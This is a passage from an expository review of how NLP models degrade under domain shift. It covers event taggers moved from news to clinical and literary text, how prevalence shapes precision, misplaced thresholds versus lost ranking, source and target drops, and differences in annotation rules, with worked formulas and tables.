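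These gains are less certain than the drops. Naik and colleagues used a single random seed for the adversarial models and gave no margins of error, so the half-point gain from reweighting on notes could easily be chance. Their headline scores of 70.0 and 72.9 are slightly optimistic because they chose the best method for each domain on the test set itself. The unlabelled text may also overlap with the test set, since its three million words are about nine-tenths of the whole MTSamples collection. Unless the 45 test notes were set aside, BERT's further pretraining included them.

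Later work has found similarly small gains from unlabelled text. *SNaRe* (2025) uses a language model to write artificial training passages for event detection in a new domain. Fine-tuning that model on unlabelled text from the target domain before it writes them added only 0.5 to 2 points of F1.

### Why Clinical BERT did no better

Clinical BERT scored 2.2 points below ordinary BERT on clinical notes and 3.1 points below on conversations, even though it was pretrained on clinical notes. Naik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the labels, which come from news. The tagger learns from them which representations indicate an event, and this transfers to notes only if BERT represents events similarly in both domains. Pretraining on clinical notes alone does not make those representations more similar. Further pretraining on an equal mix of news and medical text did help, which fits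 this explanation, but the two models also used different clinical text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding news.

Newer results suggest that clinical pretraining can help when the labelled examples are also clinical. *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models* (2025) compared six BERT-type models on health records. A version pretrained on hospital discharge notes was best at detecting medications, with an F1 of 93.6, but ordinary BERT was best at a harder task, classifying the context of each change in medication.

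Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2026), in *GLiNER-BioMed*, found a similar benefit from mixing domains. They trained a model to find whatever types of medical terms a user names, and tested it on eight biomedical datasets. Trained only on artificial biomedical examples, the model had a precision of 70.1 and a recall of 30.1. A second round of training on general text raised recall to 63.2 and lowered precision to 56.7, and F1 rose from 42.1 to 59.8. Unlike Clinical BERT, this model learned from labelled examples in both stages, so the result supports mixing domains but doesn't confirm the explanation for Clinical BERT.

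Specialised pretraining also matters less for large models than it did for BERT. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) cites studies in which general models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as versions fine-tuned for medicine.

### Newer extractors on medical text

The drop from news to medical text persists in 2026. Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran the closest successor to the 2020 experiment in *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*. They also started from TimeBank, but their target was clinical records from the 2012 i2b2 competition. They tested six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B, with seven kinds of prompt each.

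All 42 combinations were worse at finding events in clinical text than in news. F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 on news and from 0.19 to 0.45 on clinical text. Llama 4 Maverick's F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.23 when its prompt contained solved examples from TimeBank. It still fell from 0.77 to 0.24 with written instructions and no examples, so the news examples were not the main problem. As in 2020, most errors were omissions. The models missed between 66.7% and 79.5% of the clinical events.

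These figures probably exaggerate the models' difficulty with clinical language, because the two datasets define events differently. The i2b2 event types listed in *Temporal Relation Extraction in Clinical Texts* (2025) include treatments, tests, medical problems and clinical departments. One of the ten most common "events" in the clinical data is "the floor", meaning a hospital ward, which would not count as an event under the news definition. Naik and colleagues kept their medical labels much closer to TimeML, so their smaller drop is better evidence of how the change in language affects performance. The scores are not comparable either, because Iqbal and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping phrases and tested only sentences that contained at least one event.

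Time expressions make a fairer comparison, because a date or a duration means much the same in both domains. The prompted models, which are much larger than RoBERTa, had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.88 on clinical text, often higher than on news. But RoBERTa fine-tuned on TimeBank, the kind of news-trained tagger used in 2020, fell from 0.93 on news to 0.69 on clinical text. The most common time expressions in the news data are days of the week, while the clinical data has phrases such as "day of life two" and abbreviations such as "bid" (twice a day).

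Low recall is also common when general models extract medical terms without training on the target. In *AAbAAC* (2026), a general-purpose extractor had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.33 on texts about autoimmune disease, and fine-tuning mostly improved recall. In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, a prompted model identified rare disease names with a precision of 0.914 but a recall of 0.463. More detailed instructions raised recall to 0.576.

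The imbalance isn't universal, though. Across the eight datasets that Yazdani and colleagues used, the best general extractor had a precision of 56.2 and a recall of 51.6. On one of them, a collection of health records, its F1 rose from 54.7 without training on those records to 89.9 after fine-tuning on them, even though the second score used a stricter matching rule. Labelled examples from the target domain added at least 35 points, far more than any method Naik and colleagues tried without them.

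Prompted models can also do well on clinical notes when the task is narrow and the prompt defines it closely. *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) asked models to find mentions of patients' social circumstances and habits. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o4-mini reached a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 0.891 on alcohol use. Its F1 on drug use was lower, at 0.805, probably because the rules for labelling drug use are more complicated.

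## Reading precision and recall separately

The news tagger's precision was five points higher on clinical notes than on news, but its recall was thirty points lower. Precision can rise while recall falls because precision, unlike recall, depends on how common events are in the text.

### Why precision depends on the text

Let p be the prevalence of events in a text, r the tagger's recall and f its false-positive rate. Correct marks then make up rp of all the words, and false alarms make up f(1 − p), which gives:

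precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Recall is r, so it does not depend on p. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) makes the same point formally by defining r and f as probabilities given the true label, so neither changes when the label frequencies change.

Dividing the correct marks by the false alarms gives an equivalent formula that is often easier to use:

correct marks per false alarm = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

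The first factor describes the model's errors and the second describes the text.

When positives are very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate leads to low precision. Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024), in *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, fine-tuned BERT to mask people's names in British reports of drug side effects. The model wrongly masked 127 of the roughly 263,000 words that weren't names, or 0.05%. But only 179 words were names, and it masked 155 of them, so its precision was 55%. In the hospital records that supplied most of its training examples, about 1.4% of words were names. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision there would be about 96%.

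Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula with a detector that looked for sudden price movements that might mark an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates. Its precision was 100% where every date had a real announcement, 91.0% where 82% did, and 18.3% where 10.5% did. For the third set, the formula predicted 17.7%, using a false-positive rate of 36% calculated from the detector's rule, whereas averaging the first two results would have given about 95%. The first result could not have revealed the risk of false alarms, because none are possible when every date has a real announcement.

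The formula can also convert a precision measured at one prevalence to the precision at another. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends this conversion when a test set contains too many positives. People who build test sets often keep every rare case and discard most of the common ones. Suppose a classifier for a disease has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision is 98.9% on a test set where half the people have the disease, but below 1% in a population where one person in 10,000 has it.

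This conversion assumes that r and f stay the same, which is true under pure label shift but often not in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, about a third of which linked prevalence to a test's error rates. The ratio r / f can also differ between patient groups. For an exercise test for heart disease, it was 3.8 in patients with high blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. So the formula can show how a change in prevalence affects precision, but r and f still have to be measured in the new domain.

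### Almost the same F1, opposite failures

*Towards Open Domain Event Trigger Identification using Adversarial Domain Adaptation* contains an example of two failures that F1 does not distinguish. Naik and Rosé trained taggers on news from TimeBank and tested them on LitBank, a collection of 100 English literary texts, then did the reverse. LitBank's annotators mark only events that actually happened, so Naik and Rosé removed future, hypothetical and negated events from the news labels. Events make up 10.10% of the words in the news collection and 3.73% in the literature.

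The BERT tagger had these scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Literature | 73.5 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Literature | News | 88.1 | 28.2 | 42.7 |
| News | News | 79.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 |
| News | Literature | 28.1 | 84.8 | 42.2 |

The two out-of-domain F1 scores differ by only half a point. F1 stays the same if precision and recall swap values, which is nearly what happened here. Converting the scores to counts per 10,000 words shows how different the two taggers would be to use:

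| Tagger | Events in the text | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on literature, used on news | 1,010 | 285 | 725 | 38 |
| Trained on news, used on literature | 373 | 316 | 57 | 810 |

Someone checking the second tagger's output would look at about 1,130 marked words, reject seven in ten, and have 85% of the events. Checking the first tagger's output would be quick, but finding the 725 events it missed would mean reading the whole text.

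F1 is also hard to compare between domains because a high F1 is easier to reach when prevalence is high. A program that marked every word would have an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence, which is about 7 in literature and 18 in news. Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues (2008), in *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction with evaluation of cross-corpus learning*, found the same effect in biology articles. They trained and tested a system that finds protein interactions, using five collections separately. Its F1 was 56.4 on one collection, where 17% of the candidate pairs were real interactions, and 76.8 on another, where 50% were. Its AUC was almost the same on both, at 0.848 and 0.834. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so the 20-point difference in F1 is little evidence of which collection was harder.

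Precision-recall curves, which plot precision at every level of recall, have the same weakness. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes "normalized precision", a correction used in image recognition that recalculates precision at one standard prevalence for every class. The same correction would work for comparing domains.

All eight taggers in the literature and news experiments failed in the same way, including much simpler ones without BERT. Those trained on literature had precision of at least 85.0 and recall of at most 35.0 on news, while those trained on news had precision of at most 30.3 and recall of at least 68.8 on literature. The pattern therefore comes more from the two collections than from any tagger's design.

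Naik and Rosé attribute this pattern to event density, and Bayes' rule shows how that could work. Suppose a tagger marks a word when it estimates the probability of an event at over 50%. If p is the share of words in its training data that are events, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is for an event than for a non-event) must exceed (1 − p) / p. That threshold is about 26 for a tagger trained on literature and 9 for one trained on news. The literature tagger needs evidence almost three times as strong, so it marks too few words when events are common, while the news tagger marks too many when they are rare.

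Density is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Naik and Rosé looked at 50 errors that adversarial training had corrected in each domain. In news, 43 of the 50 involved vocabulary typical of that domain, such as "accord" and "ratified", compared with 22 of the 50 in literature. The medical experiment also suggests that density isn't the only cause, because recall fell by 22 points on doctor-patient conversations, where events are slightly rarer than in news.

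### How much of the change comes from prevalence

Neither study of event taggers reports false-positive rates, but the formula can be solved for f:

f = rp(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p))

In the table below, f and the last column are calculated from the published scores. The last column shows the precision the tagger would have in the new domain if events were as common there as in its source domain.

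| Tagger and test text | Prevalence | Recall | f | Precision | Precision at source prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature tagger on literature | 3.73% | 72.7 | 1.0% | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Literature tagger on news | 10.10% | 28.2 | 0.4% | 88.1 | 71.9 |
| News tagger on news | 10.10% | 84.3 | 2.4% | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| News tagger on literature | 3.73% | 84.8 | 8.4% | 28.1 | 53.1 |
| News tagger (medical study) on news | 10.88% | 86.0 | 2.5% | 80.6 | 80.6 |
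| The same tagger on clinical notes | 16.52% | 55.9 | 1.8% | 85.7 | 78.7 |
| The same tagger on conversations | 9.21% | 63.6 | 2.2% | 75.0 | 78.3 |

Events are rarer in literature, which alone would have reduced the news tagger's precision from 79.6 to about 57. The rest of the fall, to 28.1, comes from the false-positive rate rising from 2.4% to 8.4%. This split in points depends on which cause is calculated first, but a split based on the ratio of true positives to false positives does not. That ratio fell tenfold, from 3.9 to 0.39, with rarer events accounting for a factor of 2.9 and the higher false-positive rate for a factor of 3.5.

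These figures are approximate because the published densities are for whole collections, not the test sets. The news density may also include some of the events that Naik and Rosé removed. If the true news density were 8%, rarer events alone would have reduced precision to about 63.

Precision rises from news to clinical notes because events are more common in the notes. If events were as common in notes as in news, precision on notes would be about 79, slightly below the 80.6 on news. The tagger raised somewhat fewer false alarms per non-event on notes, but it also missed far more events.

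The published precision for notes and conversations also differs by almost 11 points, but at the event density of news it would be nearly equal, at 78.7 and 78.3. Naik and colleagues suggest that the specialised vocabulary of notes may explain why precision and recall are further apart in notes than in conversations. Vocabulary may well explain the lower recall in notes, but most of the difference in precision comes from event density.

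Lower prevalence and higher error rates can also reduce precision much more together than either does alone. When Verma tested the simple fake-news classifier on new topics, the share of fake articles fell from 46.1% to 11.9%. Precision fell from 99.3 to 70.1, while recall fell only from 98.8 to 95.0, and F1 dropped from 99.1 to 80.7. When Verma removed genuine articles until 46.1% of the test set was fake again, F1 recovered to 94.3. Verma therefore attributes most of the drop to prevalence and a badly placed threshold.

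Prevalence has a much smaller effect in the reverse calculation. If the classifier had kept its original error rates and only the share of fake articles had changed, F1 would have been about 97. But its false-positive rate rose almost tenfold, from 0.6% to 5.5%, an increase that lowers F1 far more when most articles are genuine than when nearly half are fake. A good score on a test set restored to the old prevalence therefore doesn't show that a model is sound, because users will encounter the new prevalence.

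### A misplaced threshold or a loss of ranking

Most classifiers score each item and label those above a threshold as positive. In a new domain, the scores can shift so that the old threshold is in the wrong place, or positives and negatives can become harder to tell apart. Moving the threshold fixes the first problem, but with the second it only trades false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

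Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 2 for positives and 0 for negatives. The threshold is 1, and 10% of items are positive.

| Scores in the new domain | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84% | 16% | 37% | 51% | 0.92 |
| All scores 1 lower | 50% | 2% | 71% | 59% | 0.92 |
| Only positives 1 lower | 50% | 16% | 26% | 34% | 0.76 |

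Recall falls to 50% in both changed domains. In the domain where all scores are lower by 1, the items keep the same ranking, so lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 restores every original figure. In the domain where only the positives score lower, a threshold of 0 brings recall back to 84%, but precision drops to 16%. Raising the threshold until precision is back to 37% leaves recall at only about 25%.

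F1 also rises from 51% to 59% when all scores fall, although the model now misses half the positives. Someone who looked only at F1 might report that the model had improved in the new domain.

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, found both problems in detectors of machine-written text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two collections and tested both versions on short news articles, 1,199 by people and 3,597 by language models writing from the same headlines. The version trained on a broad collection of web text caught only 48% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged one human article. Its AUC was 0.995, so it ranked the articles almost perfectly but missed many because the threshold was too high. The version trained on a narrower set of questions and answers caught all but ten of the machine-written articles but flagged 43% of the human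 ones. Its AUC was 0.806, so no threshold could separate the two groups cleanly.

Lowering the threshold would help the first version on news but hurt it elsewhere. On introductions to Wikipedia articles, it already flagged 17% of the human texts at the old threshold, and a lower threshold could only flag more. Each domain would need its own threshold. Morloher and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on validation data from the source domain, but such data can't show how scores will shift in the target domain. They also trained each detector only once, so the exact figures may vary between training runs.

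Fomin found similar differences between datasets with the classifier of malicious prompts. With whole datasets held out, the threshold with the best overall F1 was 0.01 rather than the usual 0.5, and it raised F1 from 79.3 to 84.8. Because Fomin found this threshold using the labels of the held-out prompts, the gain is the most a single threshold could achieve. On BIPIA, the usual threshold lowered F1 by 17 points, but AUC was only 0.655, so the classifier also ranked prompts poorly. On jayavibhav, which had the largest gap in accuracy between its usual and held-out tests, the usual threshold lowered F1 by less than one point, so moving it would hardly help.

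Verma's DistilBERT classifier had a far worse threshold problem than the simpler fake-news model. On new topics, it had a recall of 99.9 and a precision of 14.9, so it labelled about 77% of genuine articles as fake. With the best possible threshold, F1 would have risen from 25.9 to 80.2. Its AUC was still 0.965, so reporting only AUC would have made an unusable classifier look good.

Finding a better threshold can be difficult when a model is overconfident. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* tested its detector on 10,000 texts from held-out domains, and 99.4% of them received a probability below 5% or above 95%. Moving the threshold between those values would change at most 0.6% of the decisions. To avoid flagging the human writers this detector now flags, a user would have to set the threshold very close to 1.

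A threshold change can also look like successful adaptation. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested a way to add a language model's knowledge to classifiers of tabular data, including medical data. In one comparison, prevalence rose from 21% in the source data to 50% in the new data. The method seemed to improve F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but the gain disappeared when every model, including the baseline, used a threshold chosen on source data. The method still improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

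The gains from adversarial training on event tagging may have a similar explanation. In the transfer from literature to news, it raised recall from 28.2 to 35.0 and lowered precision from 88.1 to 85.0, as a lower threshold would. If the scores were normal with equal spread, as in the example above, each pair of r and f would determine the distance between the average scores of events and non-events. That distance was 2.9 standard deviations on literature. Adversarial training did not change it on news, where it was 2.1, or on clinical notes, where it was 2.2. Further pretraining increased it on conversations from 2.4 to 2.5.

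Real scores are unlikely to be normally distributed, since words such as "the" are easy to recognise as non-events, so this calculation is only suggestive. It indicates that the taggers lost some ranking ability in every new domain. One pair of precision and recall values isn't enough to tell whether adaptation restored any of that ability, so researchers would have to publish the scores or the full curves.

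### Does recall fall first?

The results below show that models in a new domain often don't follow the pattern that experience with clinical text might suggest, in which recall falls but precision stays high.

| Model and new domain | Precision | Recall | Positives in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tagger, literature to news | 88.1 | 28.2 | More common |
| Event tagger, news to clinical notes | 85.7 | 55.9 | More common |
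| Event tagger, news to conversations | 75.0 | 63.6 | Slightly rarer |
| Protein interactions, AIMed to BioInfer | 66.8 | 29.2 | More common |
| Event tagger, news to literature | 28.1 | 84.8 | Rarer |
| Protein interactions, BioInfer to AIMed | 27.2 | 87.1 | Rarer |
| Fake-news classifier, new topics | 70.1 | 95.0 | Rarer |

The protein results come from *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Kernel Methods to Extract Protein–Protein Interactions from Literature*, which predates BERT by several years. They closely match the literature and news pattern, with similar F1 scores (40.6 and 41.5) but opposite failures in precision and recall. Interactions make up about 17% of the candidate pairs in AIMed and 26% in BioInfer. AUC also fell in both directions, from 0.835 to 0.731 and from 0.811 to 0.768, so the threshold explains only part of the degradation.

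Recall tends to fall when positives are more common in the new domain, because the model has learned to predict fewer of them. Unfamiliar vocabulary can also lower recall, because a tagger that leaves most words unmarked may have too little evidence to mark a word that wasn't in its training data.

*De-identifying Spanish medical texts* suggests that unfamiliar text can reduce recall independently of prevalence. A model trained to find identifying details in MEDDOCAN, a public collection, had 80% precision and 27% recall on test radiology reports. Recall also fell in the other direction. A model trained on the radiology reports dropped from 97% to 69% recall on MEDDOCAN, while its precision stayed at 98%. A difference in how common identifying details are in the two collections does not explain both falls, because the difference would be reversed when the collections switch roles.

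The rule fails when positives are rarer, as in the transfer from news to literature, and when unfamiliar text resembles what the model is trained to detect. *PRvL* (2025) tested a BERT model that masks personal information on languages absent from its training data. Recall stayed high, at 89% in Spanish and 92% in Italian, but precision was only 41% and 30%. One possible reason is that the model mistakes ordinary words for names in languages it wasn't trained on, although the experiment did not test this. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same recall in Spanish, 88%, but its precision was 98%.

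Prompted models can also fail in either direction on the same text, so knowing the domain is not enough to predict whether precision or recall will suffer. *EPPCMinerBen* (2026) tested several models on extracting the relevant passages from messages between patients and their doctors. Without solved examples, Llama 3.3 70B had a recall of 89.8 but a precision of 58.7, because it included too much surrounding text. Two examples in the prompt raised its precision to 74.3 with a small loss of recall. QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had a precision of about 79 but a recall of only about 55.

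### What each failure costs

The effect of low precision depends on what happens to the marked items. If a person checks them, false alarms mostly waste time. If software acts on them automatically, false alarms can do direct harm, as when a fake-news filter suppresses a genuine article. Low recall is harder to notice in either case, as it was with the clinical notes.

In redaction, a missed name can reveal a patient's identity, while a false alarm hides a word that a researcher might need. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* describes a system whose developers put recall first, following their ethics board. On records from outside their own hospital data, the system had a recall of 98% and a precision of 62%. Compared with the seven teams in an earlier competition, it would have ranked first in recall and last in precision. Its F1 of 76% understates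 how well it served its purpose. With β set to 10, which gives recall far more weight, its F-score was 98%.

Meldau and colleagues checked what the model's errors meant for patients and researchers, which is more informative than either percentage. Of the 71 reports that contained a name, 13 still contained at least part of a name after redaction. A reviewer judged that one of these would identify a person directly and two more would do so when combined with other details. The precision of 55% was a minor problem for this use, because the model left 97% of all 5,042 reports untouched and removed clinically relevant information from about one in 160.

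The choice of training data mattered mainly for recall. A version trained only on hospital records found 66% of the names in the side-effect reports. Adding labelled side-effect reports to the training data raised this to 87%, but lowered precision slightly, from 59% to 55%. The whole improvement in recall came from short names such as initials, so a test that counted only full names would not have shown it.

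Even when recall is reported separately from precision, a single score can combine different problems. *Two Kinds of Recall* (Goldberg, 2023) distinguishes between finding many different ways of expressing something and finding every instance of one familiar wording. Goldberg gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa model 5,000 Wikipedia sentences that said where someone "was educated" and asked who had been educated. The model found no answer in 611, including "Evans was educated at Haverford College." In medical abstracts that stated what a condition "was treated with", it found no answer in 721 of 3,654 cases. The larger text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model, made two errors on 100 of the education sentences.

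A tagger that finds 90% of events might miss an unusual term every time, which would make one condition disappear from a hospital's records. It might instead miss one in ten mentions of a common symptom, making counts a little too low. To tell which is happening, the hospital could search its notes for a few important terms and check how often the tagger marks each one.

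## Ruling out a harder test and different labels

The news tagger's 15.6-point drop on clinical notes could have causes other than a failure to transfer. Clinical notes may be harder for any tagger, including one trained on them. The medical annotators may also have followed different rules from the news annotators or made more mistakes, in which case the tagger lost points for answers that were correct under the rules used to label its training data.

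### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues separate difficulty from transfer by adding a third score. SS is the model's in-domain score on the source, and ST is the same model's score on the target. TT is the score on the target of a model trained there. The source drop and target drop are then:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

Subtracting one from the other gives:

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

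The term in brackets compares two in-domain scores, so it doesn't depend on transfer. It is positive when the target is harder than the source.

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its source drop is 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, 5 points more than the model trained on A. The target drop on B is therefore 5 points, and the other 10 points of the source drop come from B being a harder test. A model trained on C scores 70 on C, 5 points less than the model trained on A, so the target drop on C is −5.

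The two drops can each be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios. The names are those that Calderon and colleagues use.

| Scenario | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic (A to B) | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed (A to C) | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved (C to A) | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge (C to B) | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

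The unobserved scenario is easy to miss because the model's score rises by 15 points in the new domain, even though a model trained on that domain would score higher still.

A negative target drop means that training on other data worked better than training on the target domain. This can happen by chance, but Calderon and colleagues also suggest that some domains provide poor training data. For example, a model trained only on graduate mathematics might never learn the basics, and so fail even easy questions that a model trained on school mathematics can answer.

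The choice of reference can reverse a comparison. When Naik and Rosé moved event taggers between news and literature, the source drop was 39.7 points from news to literature and 30.4 in the other direction, so the move to literature looks worse. It looks better when measured by target drop, which was 30.9 points from news to literature and 39.2 in the other direction. Difficulty accounts for only about 9 points in either direction, and most of the loss remains with either reference.

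### Drops across seven tasks

Few benchmarks have enough labelled data in every domain to calculate target drops. Calderon and colleagues built one with seven tasks and five or six domains per task, and gave every domain in a task the same amount of training data. They tested 21 models, some fine-tuned and some prompted, on more than 14,000 shifts between domains.

The first four rows of the table give F1 scores for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. The last three are for a fine-tuned T5-large, which generates text, and measure how close its output is in meaning to a reference text.

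| Task | Average in-domain score | Average score on other domains | Largest source drop | Largest target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Inference between sentences | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Question writing | 77.4 | 77.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
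| Title writing | 66.5 | 65.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

Scores fell by 24 points on average in aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a model finds each feature that a review mentions and judges the reviewer's opinion of it. They fell by only 0.3 points in question answering. But the six question-answering domains are topics within Wikipedia, such as history and technology, so this result is weak evidence about how performance changes when a model is tested on a different kind of document.

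When researchers test every pair of domains in both directions, differences in difficulty cancel out, so the average source drop equals the average target drop. The two averages differ when researchers test only on hard targets. In another of the paper's examples, which has three domains, both drops average 2.5 points over all six transfers, but over the three transfers to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7. Calderon and colleagues conclude that studies using deliberately difficult test sets have overstated how badly models transfer.

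They also found that a model's score in a new domain usually correlates more closely with the target's in-domain score than with the source's. For fine-tuned models in five of the seven tasks, the rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.95 with the target's in-domain score and −0.28 to 0.31 with the source's. A published in-domain score is therefore a poor predictor of performance on documents from another domain.

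The two sentiment tasks were exceptions, with correlations to the target's in-domain score of 0.42 for ordinary sentiment and 0.10 for aspect-based sentiment. These tasks also had the largest average drops, so target difficulty was least informative where transfer was worst. The correlation can also be high when the drop is large. For example, a model that always scored 20 points below the target-trained one would have a perfect correlation.

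Differences between domains in how common each answer is can also increase the target drop, because a model trained on the target learns the proportions there. Some questions in the question-answering data have no answer in the passage, and the benchmark normally fixes their share at 20% in every domain. When Calderon and colleagues let that share vary between 5% and 40%, RoBERTa-large's largest target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points, although its average drop stayed below half a point.

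### Small drops in scientific text

Differences in test difficulty can easily hide small drops. In *MSCINLI*, Sadat and Caragea (2024) trained RoBERTa to classify how two sentences from a research paper are related, for example whether the second contrasts with the first. They trained a separate model for each of six fields, using training sets of equal size and the same labelling method, and tested every model on all six. Each drop below is calculated from their scores and averaged over the five models trained on other fields.

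| Target field | In-domain score | Average source drop | Average target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 73.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Software engineering | 74.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Security and privacy | 74.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Hardware | 74.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Computational linguistics | 75.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Machine learning | 76.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Source drop is almost zero on machine learning papers, the easiest field, and largest on networks papers, the hardest. Target drop is nearly the same for both. For instance, the model trained on hardware papers scored 74.9 on hardware papers and 73.1 on networks papers, where a model trained on networks papers scored only 73.3.

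In 29 of the 30 transfers, the model trained on the target field scored higher, so there is probably a small transfer loss. The order of the fields is less certain. Sadat and Caragea trained each model three times, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2.5 points.

### When no target-trained model is available

The target drop is often unavailable when someone is deciding whether to deploy a transferred model, because anyone who could train a good model on the target domain would usually just use that model. Calderon and colleagues accept that the target drop is the more theoretical of the two measures.

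Where possible, *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice, compares a model trained on source data with one trained on a mixture of source and target data. Testing both on target data controls for difficulty, and the mixture requires fewer target labels than training on target data alone. For datasets with many domains split at random, such as code repositories, the benchmark instead uses the source-trained model's in-domain score as the reference, because neither group of domains should be harder on average.

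A model trained on a few hundred target examples can also be informative. More training data generally raises in-domain scores, so this model probably scores lower than one trained on a full target set. If it still outscores the transferred model, the full target drop is probably at least as large as the measured one. If it scores lower than the transferred model, the small training set may be the cause, so the comparison is inconclusive.

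Human performance can also serve as a rough reference. Sadat and Caragea asked three experts and three non-experts to label a sample of their test pairs. The experts had an average F1 of 89.3 and the non-experts 79.8, compared with 77.2 for RoBERTa on the full test set. Having people label samples from both the source and target domains would show whether they also find the target harder, although people and models can struggle with different texts.

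The target drop is more useful for deciding what to do next than for judging whether a model is good enough. If a task requires a score of 80, a model that scores 75 is inadequate whether its target drop is 5 or −5. If the drop is large, labelling some target documents will probably help. If it is close to zero, more labels of the same kind may not help much, and the task may need a stronger model or human review.

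### When annotators follow different rules

A large target drop can also come from a difference in labels. A model trained on the target learns the target's annotation rules along with its language, and both contribute to its advantage. Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing domains with the same annotation guidelines. But their aspect-based sentiment data combines collections from several projects, so different annotation rules could explain part of the 24-point drop.

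Differences in labeling rules may sometimes explain most of a drop, as Dredze, Blitzer and colleagues argued in *Frustratingly Hard Domain Adaptation for Dependency Parsing* (2007). Their parser linked each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. Trained on the Wall Street Journal, it found the right head for 90% of words in that newspaper and 84% in biomedical text.

The newspaper and biomedical annotators treated noun phrases differently. In the newspaper data, every other word in "the New York State Insurance Department" depends on "Department". The biomedical annotators gave such phrases more structure, so the main word of "the detoxication enzyme glutathione transferase P1-1" is "enzyme". The parser attached every other word to "P1-1", which is correct under the newspaper rules.

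Dredze and colleagues then gave a simpler parser the correct links between nouns, and its accuracy on biomedical text rose from 78% to 87%. Most of the loss therefore involved those links. This doesn't prove that the rules caused the loss, because the correct links would also help with phrases that were hard for other reasons. Unfamiliar vocabulary affected many of the same phrases. The error rate rose by 4 points for links between two familiar words and by 26 points for links between two unfamiliar ones, and most of the unfamiliar words were nouns.

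The results of a competition on parser adaptation fit their explanation. The organisers supplied unlabelled text from the new domains, but none of the twelve teams did much better than Dredze and colleagues, who submitted a parser with no adaptation. Unlabelled text contains a domain's vocabulary but doesn't show how annotators will label it.

Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, scored different kinds of expression separately to look for the effect of annotation rules. In coreference resolution, a model groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the doctor" and "she". Datasets differ on which expressions count as coreferent. In "he is the teacher", the annotators of PreCo, a collection of English exam texts, link "he" to "the teacher", but those of OntoNotes, which includes news and conversations,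 do not.

Porada and colleagues trained the same type of model on each dataset. These are the F1 scores on PreCo:

| Expressions in PreCo | Trained on PreCo | Trained on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 | 64.2 |
| Linked by "is", as in "he is the teacher" | 63.7 | 0.8 |
| Nouns that modify other nouns, as in "Taiwan authorities" | 77.1 | 5.0 |
| Generic nouns, as in "dogs can bark" | 70.5 | 12.0 |
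| One expression inside another, as in "he himself" | 55.9 | 11.6 |

The target drop is 12 points overall but between 44 and 72 points for the four kinds of expression that the guidelines treat differently. These make up about a third of the annotated expressions in PreCo. General difficulty with exam texts would probably not concentrate the drop in these four kinds. In the opposite transfer, the model trained on PreCo marked 1,158 expressions linked by "is" in the OntoNotes test set, where the annotators had marked 12. Many of its apparent false alarms would have been correct under PreCo's rules.

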